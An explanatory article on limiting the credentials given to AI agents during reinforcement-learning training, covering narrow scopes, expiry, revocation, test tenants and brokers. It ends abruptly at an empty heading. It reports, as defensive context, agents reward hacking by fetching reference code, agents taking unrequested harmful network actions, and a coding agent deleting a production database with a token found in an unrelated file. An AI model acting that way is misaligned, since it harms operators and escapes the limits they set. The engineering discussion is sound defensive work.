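# Scoped, short-lived and dummy credentials for agents in reinforcement learning tasks

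## Why a training task needs its own credentials

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. It can run a command, open a web page or send a request to another company's service, then read the result and choose the next step. Much of the work people want from agents requires a login, such as changing a delivery address, querying a sales database or issuing a refund. To log in, the agent must present a credential, which is any secret or signed statement that the service accepts as proof of who is calling. Examples include a password and the key that a program sends when it uses an API (application programming interface, the set of requests through which one program operates another).

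Agents learn such work partly by practice, through reinforcement learning. Developers give the model a task, let it try, score the result and adjust the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely, repeating this many thousands of times. If a task involves a login, the developers have to decide which credential to give the model. A real one makes the practice realistic, but it also gives a half-trained system control of a real account. The alternatives are credentials that permit very little, expire within minutes, open accounts with nothing real in them, or are fake. Most of the reasons for using these alternatives come from the way training works.

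### One task, many attempts

Suppose an agent's task is to refund order 4417, a $40 kettle, at an invented online shop. The shop's API can look up an order, create a refund, and edit or delete a record. A correct solution only needs to look up the order and create a $40 refund against it.

A rollout is one complete attempt at a training task, from first prompt to score. It begins when the harness, the software that runs the agent, gives the model the instruction and a description of the tools. The model writes a tool call, which is a structured request such as "look up order 4417". The harness passes the call to the shop's API and returns the answer as text, and the model writes the next call. Any code the agent writes runs in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine. When the agent stops, a checking program inspects the database and gives a score of 1 if the only change is one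 new $40 refund against order 4417, and 0 otherwise. The task, tools, services and scoring rule make up the environment.

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sandbox platform behind the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models. The paper divides the training loop into three stages: the system generates rollouts, computes scores, and uses both to update the model's parameters. The updated model then generates the next batch of rollouts.

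The refund task is similar to tasks that Amazon has trained on. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) started from 10,000 tool-use tasks spread over 1,000 synthetic environments, each with its own database and a server offering about 35 tools to read and write it. The reward was 1 or 0 and depended only on the database's final state. They ran 3,072 rollouts per training step and kept the model from step 68, so one stage of one model's training took roughly 209,000 rollouts. Coding agents run at a similar or larger scale. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Sandman* that another Amazon system created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks. (There were fewer rollouts than sandboxes, because grading uses a separate sandbox.) A single job on DeepSeek's platform may request up to 32,000 sandboxes. Nobody can approve requests one at a time at that rate.

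Chang and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the agent attempts the same task several times and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average. When training their search agent, they used groups of sixteen attempts, or rollouts. If the refund task were run this way against the live shop, sixteen correct rollouts would pay the customer $640 for a $40 kettle. If the shop's software rejected a second refund, the first success would make the task impossible for the other fifteen rollouts, and their scores would be meaningless. So even an agent that makes no mistakes needs a separate copy of the database for each rollout, and a credential that opens only that copy.

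### Why wrong actions are certain

Task selection guarantees that agents in training make mistakes. Comparing a group of attempts yields no signal if they all pass or all fail, so Chang and colleagues removed the tasks that their model already solved reliably and the ones it never solved. The agent gets each of the roughly 2,000 remaining tasks wrong some of the time. Some failures are harmless, as when the agent gives up. In others, the agent writes to the database. It might issue a refund against order 4471, refund $4,000 because it mistook dollars for cents, or issue a second refund after the first request timed out.

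In reinforcement learning, an agent has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, or it has nothing to learn from. Some of these will be actions that no designer listed. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's guide to this kind of training, Verma (2026) says that an agent able to take real actions must train on a sandboxed copy or an imitation of the site, never on the live one, because an exploring agent can press a real delete button ten thousand times overnight.

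The arithmetic is short. Suppose that one rollout in 10,000 contains some particular harmful action. Over 209,000 rollouts the expected number of occurrences is about 21, and if the rollouts are independent the chance of seeing none is below one in a billion. Even an action with odds of one in a million has about a 19% chance of turning up at least once. (Both rates are invented.)

None of this requires ill intent. Huang and colleagues report an agent that searched every file from the root directory downwards, accessed a kernel file that triggered a bug, and crashed the machine's operating system. Another agent ran attack commands inside its own container that were meant for a separate target machine. A third started a command that prints the same line forever, and the platform stored tens of gigabytes of the output. The episode in *Let It Flow* (2025), a report from a team at Alibaba, is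 harder to explain as clumsiness. The team's agents took harmful actions on the network that no task prompt had requested, and the team learned of them from firewall alerts, not from the training curves.

The rate of a harmful action also changes during training, because training makes whatever scores well more common. This includes reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. The coding agents in *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) obtained the reference source code instead of solving the problem, and the developers responded by disabling Git commands, hiding the repository's history and blocking network access to all but listed services. In the shop example, a checker that looks only for a $40 refund on order 4417 gives full marks to an agent that refunds every order of the day, and the training update then makes that behavior more frequent.

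Reinforcement learning researchers knew the general problem as safe exploration well before language-model agents existed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a robot helicopter, which a programmer can protect with a hard-coded climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. That works when the dangers are few and known, but nobody could list every danger for an agent running a power grid. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) points out that a correct objective does not remove the difficulty, because an agent that would avoid a catastrophe once trained may still cause it while learning. *Absolutist AI* (2023) argues that for some acts even one trial is too many. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves, roughly, that an agent that explores enough to become optimal in every possible environment will end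 up destroyed or incapacitated in a dangerous one. Two of the remedies in the 2016 paper apply to credentials almost unchanged: simulated exploration, where nothing is real, and bounded exploration, where the agent acts freely inside a region in which even the worst action is recoverable. The same paper concedes that some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary, because simulators are imperfect.

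### Who is calling, and what the caller may do

When the agent's refund request reaches the shop, the API checks who is calling (authentication) and whether that caller may issue the refund (authorisation). Each failure has its own HTTP error code. According to the MDN web documentation page *401 Unauthorized*, a server returns code 401 when a request lacks valid credentials, which is an authentication failure despite the word "unauthorized". Code 403, "forbidden", means that the credentials are valid but the caller lacks permission. An agent that sends an expired key for order 4417 gets a 401, while an agent whose valid key lets it read orders but not refund them gets a 403 when it attempts the refund.

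*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also separates authentication from authorisation for agents. The common standards make the same distinction. OAuth handles authorisation, and OpenID Connect, which is built on OAuth, adds authentication.

The distinction matters because most of what goes wrong in training passes the identity check. The refund against order 4471 comes from the real caller, so stronger proof of identity wouldn't prevent it. The permission check depends on the credential's scope, which is the set of actions and resources the credential permits. A scope of "may create refunds" allows the mistaken refund, while "may create refunds on order 4417" blocks it. Neither scope stops an agent from refunding the right order twice, unless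 the shop also enforces a limit on the amount.

Under the principle of least privilege, a credential should permit only what the task needs. Booth and colleagues leave open how to apply this to an agent whose required actions are hard to predict at deployment. Training is arguably the easier case. Chang and colleagues discarded every task that neither a strong teacher model nor the starting model ever passed, so each task they kept had at least one successful rollout, and the permissions used in that rollout are enough to complete the task. Other sets of permissions may also be enough, so an agent that finds a different valid route could be denied access that the designer never meant to block.

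### An account of expected damage

A small piece of bookkeeping helps to keep the various designs apart. It is this text's own and comes from no published model. Damage can reach the outside world in two ways, through what the agent does with a credential and through the credential escaping. For actions,

expected damage = N × Σ p(a) × s(a) × d(a)

where N is the number of rollouts, the sum runs over all harmful actions a, p(a) is the chance per rollout that the agent tries action a, s(a) is 1 if the credential permits the action and 0 if it does not, and d(a) is what the action costs. For leaks,

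expected damage = N × q × h

where q is the chance per rollout that the credential leaks and h is the harm that someone can do with it in its remaining life.

In the shop example, with invented numbers, a one-in-a-thousand chance per rollout of refunding the wrong $40 order gives an expected loss of about $8,400 over 209,000 rollouts. A one-in-a-million chance per rollout of deleting the whole order table, at a cost of $500,000, gives about $104,500. The rare action accounts for most of the expected loss, as it often will in calculations like this. It is also the easiest to prevent with a narrow key, since no refund task needs permission to delete anything.

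| Design | Term | In the refund task |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | s(a) | The key can refund order 4417 and do nothing else |
| Short time to live (how long a credential stays valid after issue) | h | A stolen key stops working within minutes |
| Test tenant (a separate account on a real service, holding only invented data) | d(a) | The refund goes through and no money moves |
| Mock backend (a program that imitates a service and has no connection to it) | d(a) | There is no shop, only a convincing reply |
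| Credential broker (a service outside the sandbox that adds the real credential to approved requests) | q | The agent never holds the key, so it has nothing to leak |

None of the designs in the table changes p(a). Their main appeal is that they protect without relying on the agent to behave well, which it is still being trained to do. They also leave N unchanged, because the agent learns from repetition.

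The table also shows which terms each measure leaves unchanged. A broker keeps the key out of the sandbox, but a mistaken refund that it approves costs as much as before. Expiry does little about mistakes, because the key has to work for the whole rollout. Some measures reduce more than one term. Narrowing a key's scope lowers h as well as s(a), because the key is worth less to a thief if it leaks. Similarly, a leaked key to a test tenant exposes only invented data.

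The terms s(a) and h are easy to misjudge. The value of s(a) depends on what the system enforces rather than what its configuration specifies. Yan and colleagues checked six sandboxes labelled as having no outbound network access, and all six reached the internet because the component that installed the block was missing. The value of h is easy to misjudge because a credential can outlast the rollout it served. In a stress test of the same system, 5,904 sandboxes abandoned by their callers remained until a general clean-up at the end. Any key inside one of these sandboxes works until it expires or someone revokes it.

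### Rollouts are not independent

The main weakness of this bookkeeping is that it counts rollouts as separate trials, even though they often share a model, a host machine or a credential.

When rollouts share a model, the formula for actions still holds on average, provided that p(a) is the average rate over the whole run, but the odds of a quiet run no longer hold. Rollouts in the same batch use the same model, or nearly the same, so an agent that confuses dollars with cents may do it hundreds of times within minutes and then, after an update, never again. The expected loss is the same as for scattered errors, but it arrives all at once, and a daily limit or an alarm that could handle scattered errors may not be enough.

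On a shared host, an agent may be able to use credentials other than its own. A node on DeepSeek's platform can hold up to 3,200 containers, and containers on one machine share its kernel, so an agent that crashes the kernel also ends its neighbours' rollouts. Yan and colleagues run model-written code as the root user on a shared kernel and state that they do not claim protection against a malicious neighbour. A live check of an earlier version of their system found that an unrelated container could run commands inside other sandboxes. An agent that can do this can take any action permitted by any key within its reach. Yan and colleagues have since required a separate token, a credential sent with each request, for every sandbox. It also helps that these sandboxes carry no service-account token, which a program uses to identify itself to the cluster that runs it.

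A leaked shared key does more damage than a leaked separate key. The shared key must open every copy of the shop and stay valid for the whole run, and revoking it halts every rollout at once, while a separate key opens one copy for the few minutes that its rollout lasts. The damage per leak, h, is therefore larger for a shared key, and estimates of expected damage need to reflect this. If all 209,000 rollouts use one key, N × q × h counts the loss of the same secret several times, and the expected damage is nearer to h × (1 − (1 − q)^N). With a leak chance of one in 100,000 per rollout, that is 0.88 × h, against 2.09 × h for separate keys, but the two results can't be compared without using a different h for each.

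## Limiting what a task credential can do

Each rollout's key needs a narrow scope, because giving every rollout its own key achieves little if each key has administrator privileges. Designers of training tasks are unusually well placed to choose that scope, since they start with a working solution and can rerun the task as often as they like. An employer setting up an account for a new clerk has neither advantage and tends to grant whatever access the job might one day need. Software teams also tend to grant too much access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs attached to a code repository) had more privileges than they needed.

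### From a task to a scope

Deriving the credential's permissions starts with a reference solution, a sequence of calls that earns full marks. For order 4417, the only calls are the lookup and the $40 refund. The service's request log is a safer source for the list of calls than the documentation, because client libraries often make extra calls of their own.

The next calls to add to the scope are those that other correct solutions make. One agent may list the customer's orders to find the kettle, and another may read the refund back to confirm that it went through. Both deserve a score of 1, so the scope should allow both calls. Successful rollouts by a stronger model are a good source of such alternatives, but someone still has to read them, because a rollout can score 1 by a shortcut, and copying its calls into the scope would permit that shortcut.

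The designer then matches each call to a permission, and the match may not be unique. Google publishes the scopes that authorise each method of its APIs, and any one of them is enough. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, found that 46% of the methods that need a scope list more than one, and that one method lists 73. Xu writes M(s) for the set of operations that scope s authorises. A grant F, which is a set of scopes, then permits

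A(F) = ⋃ M(s), taken over all s in F,

and it suffices for a task T if T ⊆ A(F). A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant permits only part of what it permits. For 3.2% of the tasks that Xu generated from Google's tables, and for 29.8–33.3% of those from Microsoft Graph (Microsoft's API for mail, files and user accounts), there were several minimal grants, each permitting something the others did not. These rates describe the vendors' tables and may not match what working agents need.

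A task that reads a project's metadata in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, could use either of two scopes. The *bigquery* scope covers 286 methods in 10 services and allows writing, while the *cloud-platform.read-only* scope covers 565 methods in 27 services but allows only reading. The read-only scope is the better choice if the account holds only invented data, because a mistaken write is then more likely to ruin a rollout than the broader read access is. If the account can reach real data, the broader read access may be the greater risk.

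After the mapping, the designer removes everything else and tests what is left. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest published version of this test, built to catch malicious instructions in the rule files that coding agents read. A language model translates the file into a list of permissions. The system then deletes one permission at a time, restores the project to its starting state and runs the same task with and without that permission. If both results pass the project's tests, the task did not need the permission. The method flagged all 314 malicious files and wrongly flagged 3 of 85 harmless ones, at an average cost of $0.22 per file. At that price, testing the roughly 2,000 tasks that Chang and colleagues kept would cost about $440, though tasks that call an API may cost more or less.

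Deleting a permission may change nothing because another one still covers the same access, so Shi and colleagues compare what the two configurations actually allow before they draw a conclusion. Applying the method to scope design raises another problem, because each deletion starts again from the full list. Two permissions that can replace each other, such as "look up one order" and "list the customer's orders", therefore both look unnecessary, but removing both breaks the task. A designer who wants to keep both routes open should replay every recorded solution and drop a permission only if all of them still pass.

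The last test checks that forbidden calls fail. The designer uses the agent's credential inside the sandbox to try to refund order 4471, delete an order and read another customer's record. Each attempt should return a 403, since a 401 or a timeout doesn't show that the scope works. *Permission Denied* (2026), which measures coding agents under strict security policies, makes such attempts before every run and doesn't start the run if any restriction is inactive. The six Amazon sandboxes that reached the internet despite their "no network" label would have failed a check like this.

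### One refund at three widths

Suppose that the agent works on the shop's database directly, by writing commands in SQL, the standard database language. The shop has 200,000 orders averaging $60. The database caps each refund at the order's total and accepts one refund per order. Customer 812, who bought the kettle, has six orders worth $310 in all. (All of this is invented. The commands below are for PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database.)

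An agent with an administrator login can run any database command, including `DROP SCHEMA public CASCADE`, which deletes every table in the default part of the database. A PostgreSQL superuser can also use a variant of the `COPY` command to start programs on the machine that runs the database, and so destroy other rollouts' copies of the database on the same server.

A database role is a named account with its own list of permissions. The second design gives the agent a role that can read the *orders* and *refunds* tables and add rows to *refunds*. It can't delete anything or see the other tables. The most damaging single command the agent could run would copy every order into *refunds* and pay out $12 million.

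The third design adds row-level security, which filters the rows that a role can reach within a table:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
ALTER TABLE refunds ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders FOR SELECT TO rollout_193
  USING (customer_id = 812);
CREATE POLICY own_refunds ON refunds FOR INSERT TO rollout_193
  WITH CHECK (order_id IN
    (SELECT id FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 812));
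```

The `USING` condition applies to existing rows, so the agent sees six orders. The `WITH CHECK` condition applies to rows the agent tries to add. When row-level security is on and no policy matches, PostgreSQL denies access, so the agent would need one more policy to read refunds back.

| Credential | Worst single command | Loss in the invented shop |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator login | Delete every table, or run a program on the server | The whole shop, and perhaps neighbouring rollouts |
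| Role limited to two tables | Refund every order | $12 million |
| The same role with row-level security for one customer | Refund all six of the customer's orders | $310 |

The cap and the one-refund rule matter as much as the role. Without them, even the narrowest of these credentials could refund a million dollars for the kettle, because the row policy restricts only whose orders the agent can refund. Changing the `WITH CHECK` condition to `order_id = 4417 AND amount <= 40` would limit the worst case to the correct refund.

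If every rollout has a disposable copy of the shop, no money is at stake, however broad the credential's scope. Scope still matters because the checking program reads the same database, and an agent with an administrator login can alter any records the checker relies on.

PostgreSQL does not apply row-level security policies to superusers or, by default, to the role that owns the table. If a pipeline creates the tables and runs the rollout through the same account, the policies have no effect and PostgreSQL raises no error. The rollout also has to log in as a restricted role, because if it logs in as a privileged role and then switches to a restricted one, an agent that can write SQL can switch back.

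Using separate accounts to build an environment and to train in it keeps the agent from owning the tables it works on. At DeepSeek, where agents build many of the training environments, Huang and colleagues give these builders different accounts from the agents that later train there. They also delete leftover build data before saving an environment. Their stated concern is that reference answers might leak from building into training. The checker arguably needs a third account, since it has to read rows that the agent should not see.

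### Narrow permissions on other services

Most services don't let customers write row policies. They often offer OAuth scopes instead, which are short text labels such as "refunds:write" whose meaning each service defines. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) criticizes scopes for specifying a kind of operation but not its arguments. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, describes the same proposal and contrasts permission to make transfers with permission to transfer $100 to Bob. In the refund task, a typical scope is as broad as the two-table role. Some OAuth extensions help on services that support them, and *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) lists the main ones. Resource indicators tie a token to one server, and Rich Authorization Requests can carry details such as an amount and a payee.

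Code hosts can usually limit a token to specific repositories. GitHub's older "classic" tokens with the *repo* scope can access every repository their owner can. Its fine-grained tokens can be limited to a single repository, with separate settings for reading code, writing code and editing issues. An agent fixing one bug only needs a token that can read and write code in one repository.

Cloud providers let a caller narrow a role at the moment of use. At Amazon Web Services, a program that takes on a role can attach a session policy, and the session can then do only what both documents allow:

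effective permissions = role's permissions ∩ session policy

Suppose the role can read and write a whole storage area, and the session policy allows reading and deleting in the folder for task 4417. The session can only read files in that folder, because the session policy omits writing and the role doesn't allow deleting. One role can therefore serve a whole training run while the harness writes a short policy for each rollout. However, a storage area can have its own policy that names the session directly, and permissions granted there apply even if the role or session policy doesn't grant them.

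Macaroons, a token format that researchers at Google and two universities published in 2014, can be narrowed without contacting the service at all. The service starts from a secret key k and an identifier, and computes a tag with a keyed hash function, H, which is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. Each added restriction is hashed with the previous tag as its key:

t₀ = H(k, identifier)
t₁ = H(t₀, "order = 4417")
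t₂ = H(t₁, "amount ≤ 40")

The token contains only the identifier, the list of restrictions and the latest tag. Anyone who holds it can add a restriction by computing the next tag. Removing "amount ≤ 40" would require t₁, which nobody can work out from t₂. When the token arrives, the service recomputes the chain from k, checks that the final tag matches and checks that the request meets every restriction. A harness could hold one macaroon for the run and derive 209,000 narrower ones on its own. It has to give the agent only the narrowed token, since an agent that also holds the original can use that instead and avoid the restriction.

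A repeated refund needs a different remedy. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a single-use grant for one exact change. The service makes the change and uses up the grant in one indivisible step. The proposal targets mismatches between approvals and actions, which occur in practice. In 12 of 17 fixed security advisories from three agent products, the software executed an action that the approval did not cover.

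### Automatic policies

Writing a scope by hand for each of several thousand tasks is slow, and several groups have tried to automate it. The best-developed system is Shi, He and colleagues' *Progent* (2025), which checks every tool call against a list of rules before the call runs. A rule allows or forbids a tool under conditions on its arguments, such as "send a message only if the recipient is Alice", and any call that matches no rule fails. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that evaluates logical formulas, then checks whether the new rules permit only calls that the old ones permitted. Changes that pass this check take effect, and the rest need approval.

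*Progent* tests its rules against instructions that an attacker hides in emails and web pages. On AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for this, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 2.5% with the first set of rules alone and to 1.0% with updates. On a second benchmark it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The simulated user approved every expansion of what the rules allowed, so a stricter user might do better. These figures don't transfer directly to training, where the harmful call usually comes from the agent's own mistake or experiment. *Progent* also doesn't protect against misuse of calls that the task requires.

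In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) used a small language model to predict which of 15 permissions an office task needs from its description, without adding rules on arguments. Noyan weighted each permission by risk and compared the result with an agent that holds all 15. Limits by department removed 27.9% of the weighted total, and adding the prediction raised this to 84.4%. But the measure also counts permissions removed by mistake, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. Of 100 test tasks, 21% lost at least one permission they needed, above the 10% limit Noyan had set in advance. In training, every rollout of such a task would fail. A designer with a reference solution would notice this at once, which is a strong reason to treat a predicted scope as a first draft and test it.

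*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* tests general-purpose models on writing file permissions for 120 terminal tasks. According to the summary in *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), the models frequently leave out permissions that the task needs and include others that it does not. Choosing from a list seems easier. When Xu offered six leading models a set of sufficient grants, they picked a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions.

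Another approach is to train the agent to use less authority. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) gave each task a reference solution and a reviewed limit on the authority the task justifies, measured along six dimensions that include writing, reading secrets and reaching outside the environment. The reward gives up to 0.60 for finishing the task and subtracts for authority beyond the limit and for attempts that the environment blocked. In the best of three runs, training reduced the share of test episodes in which a small model exceeded its authority from 4.56% to 0.79%, and the model also completed more tasks. On a smaller test set, the model from that run completed about 98% of tasks safely, compared with 86% for each of the other two.

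Unlike a scope, this method lowers p(a), the chance that the agent attempts a harmful action, but not by enough to replace a scope. At a rate of 0.79%, a run of 209,000 rollouts would still include about 1,650 episodes of excess authority. Tu and Tu recommend the method only in addition to permission checks and sandboxes.

### Where scoping breaks

Some credentials allow much more than the people who create them realise. In April 2026, news outlets reported that a coding agent had deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, founder Jer Crane said that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credential mismatch during routine work and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It used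 a token it had found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it worked for Railway's entire API, including deleting volumes. Crane said that nothing had warned him of this.

The deletion took nine seconds and destroyed the backups in the same volume. ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds* adds that the newest backup Crane could find at first was three months old. He later confirmed that the data had been recovered. If his account of the details is right, the safety rules in the project's configuration did not stop the agent, but a token that could only manage domains would have.

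If a provider issues only keys with broad permissions, the harness can check the arguments of each call before passing it on. Agent frameworks may not do this by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined three common toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three limit which tools an agent can use, and the paper criticises common defaults for relying on this limit as authorisation for each call.

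A second weakness is permission to create further credentials. Xu describes a Microsoft Graph task that lists and creates permission grants, for which either of two permissions is enough. One reaches 355 endpoints (addresses that accept requests) and the other 11, though Microsoft gives both the same risk level. The second looks safer by endpoint count, but its purpose is to grant access. Session policies restrict only the session, so an agent can also escape them if it can create a new user, give it permissions and issue it a key. Huang and colleagues report that on DeepSeek's platform nobody can grant a permission they do not hold. This stops an agent from creating a key with more permissions than its own, but it could still create one with the same permissions, which might keep working after the harness cancels the first. Few training tasks need to create users, roles or keys, so the simplest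 remedy is to leave those permissions out.

Permissions that are harmless separately can also cause harm when combined. If the shop caps refunds at the order's total, "create a refund" is fairly safe, and so is "edit an order". But an agent with both can raise the kettle's price to $4,000 and then refund it in full. Testing forbidden calls one by one would not reveal this. *AgentCap* (2026) includes rules that prevent an agent from holding both permissions in such a pair. The evidence for these rules is weak so far. In Noyan's experiment, they added no measurable benefit when used with the prediction model. Without the model, they removed 11.5–13.6% of the weighted total in three departments, but blocked 6–31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Noyan concludes that such rules need finer permission categories and should apply while the agent is working.

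Finally, sharing one credential among many rollouts widens its scope. If sixteen rollouts for sixteen different customers use one database role, the row policy has to admit all sixteen customers, so each agent can also refund the other fifteen. The log also shows the same name for every rollout, so when a $4,000 refund appears, the developers can't tell which rollout made it or penalise the right one. Separate credentials avoid both problems with little extra work. A macaroon can include the rollout's number as one of its restrictions, and the harness can use the same number as the session name recorded in Amazon's logs.

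## Making credentials expire, and revoking them

A key that can refund only order 4417 will still work next week unless it expires or the harness revokes it. A key expires when its time to live runs out, and revoking it means cancelling it before then. Revocation is faster, but unlike expiry it depends on clean-up code, and the harness may crash before that code runs. A sensible design therefore revokes every key when its rollout ends and sets a time to live in case that fails. Huang and colleagues manage DeepSeek's sandboxes the same way. The caller normally stops a sandbox, and if it doesn't, the platform reclaims the sandbox when its time to live runs out.

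### The life of a credential

In the refund task, the harness prepares a fresh copy of the shop and then requests a token for it. The harness has to authenticate itself to do this, preferably through workload identity, in which the platform confirms the identity of a running program without a stored password. The shop returns a token for order 4417, and the harness records the token's identifier and expiry time before it starts the agent. If the rollout outlasts the token, the harness gets another. Any credential it uses to get one, such as an OAuth refresh token, has to stay outside the sandbox, because the agent, or anyone who steals the credential, could use it to keep renewing access.

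When the agent stops, the harness should revoke its token before the checking program runs. Otherwise, a process the agent left running in the background could use the token to change the database while the checker reads it. Yan and colleagues tried eight scenarios in which a command might leave processes behind after a timeout or reset. Their clean-up handled seven, but in the other, a process that had started its own session survived the reset. The checker has its own account, so revoking the agent's token doesn't affect it.

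Providers restrict how short or long a token's life can be:

| Credential | Usual life | Permitted range | Ending it early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services role session | 1 hour | 15 minutes to 12 hours | A policy that denies every session begun before a given time |
| GitHub App installation token (for automated access to repositories) | 1 hour | Fixed | One request to GitHub revokes it |
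| Kubernetes service-account token | 1 hour | 10 minutes or more | Delete the pod (group of containers) to which it is tied |
| Microsoft Entra access token | 60–90 minutes | 10 minutes to 1 day | Usually impossible; some services react within about 15 minutes |

In Amazon's system, a harness that uses one role to take on another gets credentials that last at most an hour, even if the second role allows longer sessions. The standard way to revoke a session cuts off every session of the same role that began before the revocation, so if a whole run shares one role, stopping one rollout this way also stops the others. The administrator can instead write a narrower policy that names a single session. Amazon warns that policy changes take time to reach all of its servers.

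Databases have a trap of their own. PostgreSQL can attach an expiry date to a role's password, but it checks the date only at login. A connection that the agent opened earlier keeps working. To end the access of the role from the refund example, the harness has to block new logins and then close the open connections, in that order, or the agent can reconnect in between:

```sql
ALTER ROLE rollout_193 NOLOGIN;
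SELECT pg_terminate_backend(pid) FROM pg_stat_activity
  WHERE usename = 'rollout_193';
```

### Tokens that nobody can recall

How fast revocation takes effect depends on how the service checks a token. Some tokens are random strings that the service looks up in a table, so deleting a token's row makes the next request that uses it fail.

Others are self-contained. A JSON Web Token, the most common kind, is a piece of text that contains the caller's identity, the scope, the expiry time and the issuer's digital signature. The service verifies the signature with the issuer's public key, checks the expiry time against its own clock and accepts the request if both are valid. It contacts nobody, so the check is quick and works even when the issuer is offline. However, the issuer can't revoke the token. Even if it closes the account and marks the token as cancelled in its own records, the service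 never reads those records, so the token stays valid until it expires. Macaroons have the same limitation. An expiry time is one more restriction in the chain of hashes, and recomputing the chain gives the service no information about anything that happened after issue.

To make revocation work for such tokens, the service has to ask the issuer about each one as it arrives, or keep a list of revoked identifiers. The list stays manageable if tokens are short-lived, because the service can drop an entry once the token would have expired anyway. Its maximum size is roughly

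entries = tokens revoked per hour × TTL in hours.

One unit of DeepSeek's platform serves about 3 million sandboxes a day. If each sandbox had one token and the harness revoked them all, the revocation list would hold at most 125,000 unexpired tokens if tokens lasted an hour, and 3 million if they lasted a day. Services often check a local copy of the list, and a service that refreshes its copy every minute will accept a revoked token for up to a minute.

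### How long a leaked token works

Suppose a rollout lasts L, its token has a time to live of τ (at least as long as L), and the token leaks at a random moment in the rollout. On average the leak happens halfway through, so

mean remaining life = τ − L/2.

For a 40-minute rollout, that is 40 minutes for a one-hour token and 23 hours 40 minutes for a one-day token. For a one-year token, like those issued during one of OpenAI's 2026 incidents, it is almost the whole year.

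If the harness always revokes the token at the end, the time to live drops out of the formula and the mean is L/2, or 20 minutes. Real clean-up fails for some fraction f of rollouts, which gives

mean remaining life = (1 − f) × L/2 + f × (τ − L/2).

The stress test in which Yan and colleagues found thousands of abandoned sandboxes gives a pessimistic value of f. The job had created 13,516 sandboxes for rollouts, and its manager deleted 7,612 of them. Agents might still have been using up to 1,723 of the rest, so at least 4,181, or 31% of the total, remained after their callers were gone. A harness that revokes each token as it deletes the sandbox would have left at least that share of tokens unrevoked.

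| TTL | No revocation | Revocation always works | Revocation fails for 31% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 40 minutes | 20 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 1 day | 23 hours 40 minutes | 20 minutes | 7 hours 33 minutes |

So a credential's time to live matters mainly when clean-up fails. But remaining life only roughly approximates h, the harm someone can do with a leaked credential. A script can copy an order table in seconds, so cutting a token's life from an hour to half an hour may not reduce the harm much.

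### Expiry as a false lesson

The arguments so far favour the shortest possible token lifetime, but a shorter lifetime makes it more likely that the token will expire while the agent is still working. If it does, the shop returns a 401, the refund never happens, and the checker gives a score of 0, as it would for a wrong answer.

Under GRPO, the training method that compares several attempts at one task, the effect on learning is easy to calculate. Each rollout gets an advantage, a number that determines how strongly the update makes its actions more likely (if positive) or less likely (if negative):

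advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose eight agents, the group size that Yan and colleagues used, are all on course to issue the correct refund. Seven finish in time and score 1. The eighth takes longer, perhaps because it reads the order back to check its work, and scores 0 because its token expires. The mean score is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the slow rollout gets an advantage of (0 − 0.875)/0.331 = −2.65 and each of the others gets +0.38. (With the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight, the figures are −2.47 and +0.35.) The update makes checking one's work less likely and finishing early more likely, although the slow solution was just as good.

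Chang and colleagues did not divide by the standard deviation when they trained their search agent, because the division magnifies noise in the scores. Doing the same here would shrink the two figures to −0.875 and +0.125, but the slow rollout would still have seven times the weight of each of the others and would still push the model in the wrong direction.

If the token had lasted, all eight rollouts would have scored 1, and a trainer like Chang and colleagues' would have dropped the group as uninformative. An expired token can therefore bring a task that the agent has already mastered back into training, where the agent can learn only from the expiry. If a task is so long that all eight tokens expire, all eight rollouts score 0 and the trainer drops the group, so the model never learns from tasks that long.

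A token that comfortably covers the median rollout can still expire in a large share of groups, because some rollouts run much longer. In a week's sample from DeepSeek's platform, Huang and colleagues found a median sandbox lifetime of 17.4 minutes for containers and 15.5 minutes for small virtual machines, but 1% of each lasted more than three hours. If container lifetimes follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for durations, with a 99th percentile of three hours, about 11% exceed one hour. If every token lasted an hour and lifetimes within a group were independent, about 60% of groups of eight rollouts would contain at least one expired token. These figures are rough, since a sandbox also exists during set-up and testing, and attempts at the same task tend to have similar lengths.

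### Keeping expiry out of the score

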